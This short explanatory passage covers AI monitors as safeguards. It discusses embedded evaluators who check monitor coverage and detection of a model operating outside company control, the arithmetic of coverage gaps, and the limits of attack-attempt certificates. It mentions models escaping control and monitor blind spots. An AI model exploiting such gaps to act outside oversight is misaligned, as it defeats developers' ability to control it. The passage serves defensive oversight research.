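Using a monitor as the only safeguard requires evidence about cases that nobody has tried, and the monitor must run everywhere the model is used. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims about their monitors, namely that they cover every internal use of a model and that they would detect a model operating outside the company's control. Coverage and detection are both necessary, since a monitor that catches 99% of the bad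 cases it checks but runs on only 80% of the traffic catches about 79% overall.

If a single miss could be catastrophic, the developer needs a proof, not just sampled tests, that no permitted input can change the decision without raising an alarm. Researchers have such proofs only for small networks and limited sets of inputs, so a summary of a large language model should not be the only safeguard against a severe harm. Statistical certificates are not a substitute for these proofs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates for how many attempts an AI agent can make at a dangerous task before success becomes too likely. It warns against treating them as unconditional, because they depend on assumptions that the audits do not test, and different assumptions can change the permitted number of attempts substantially.
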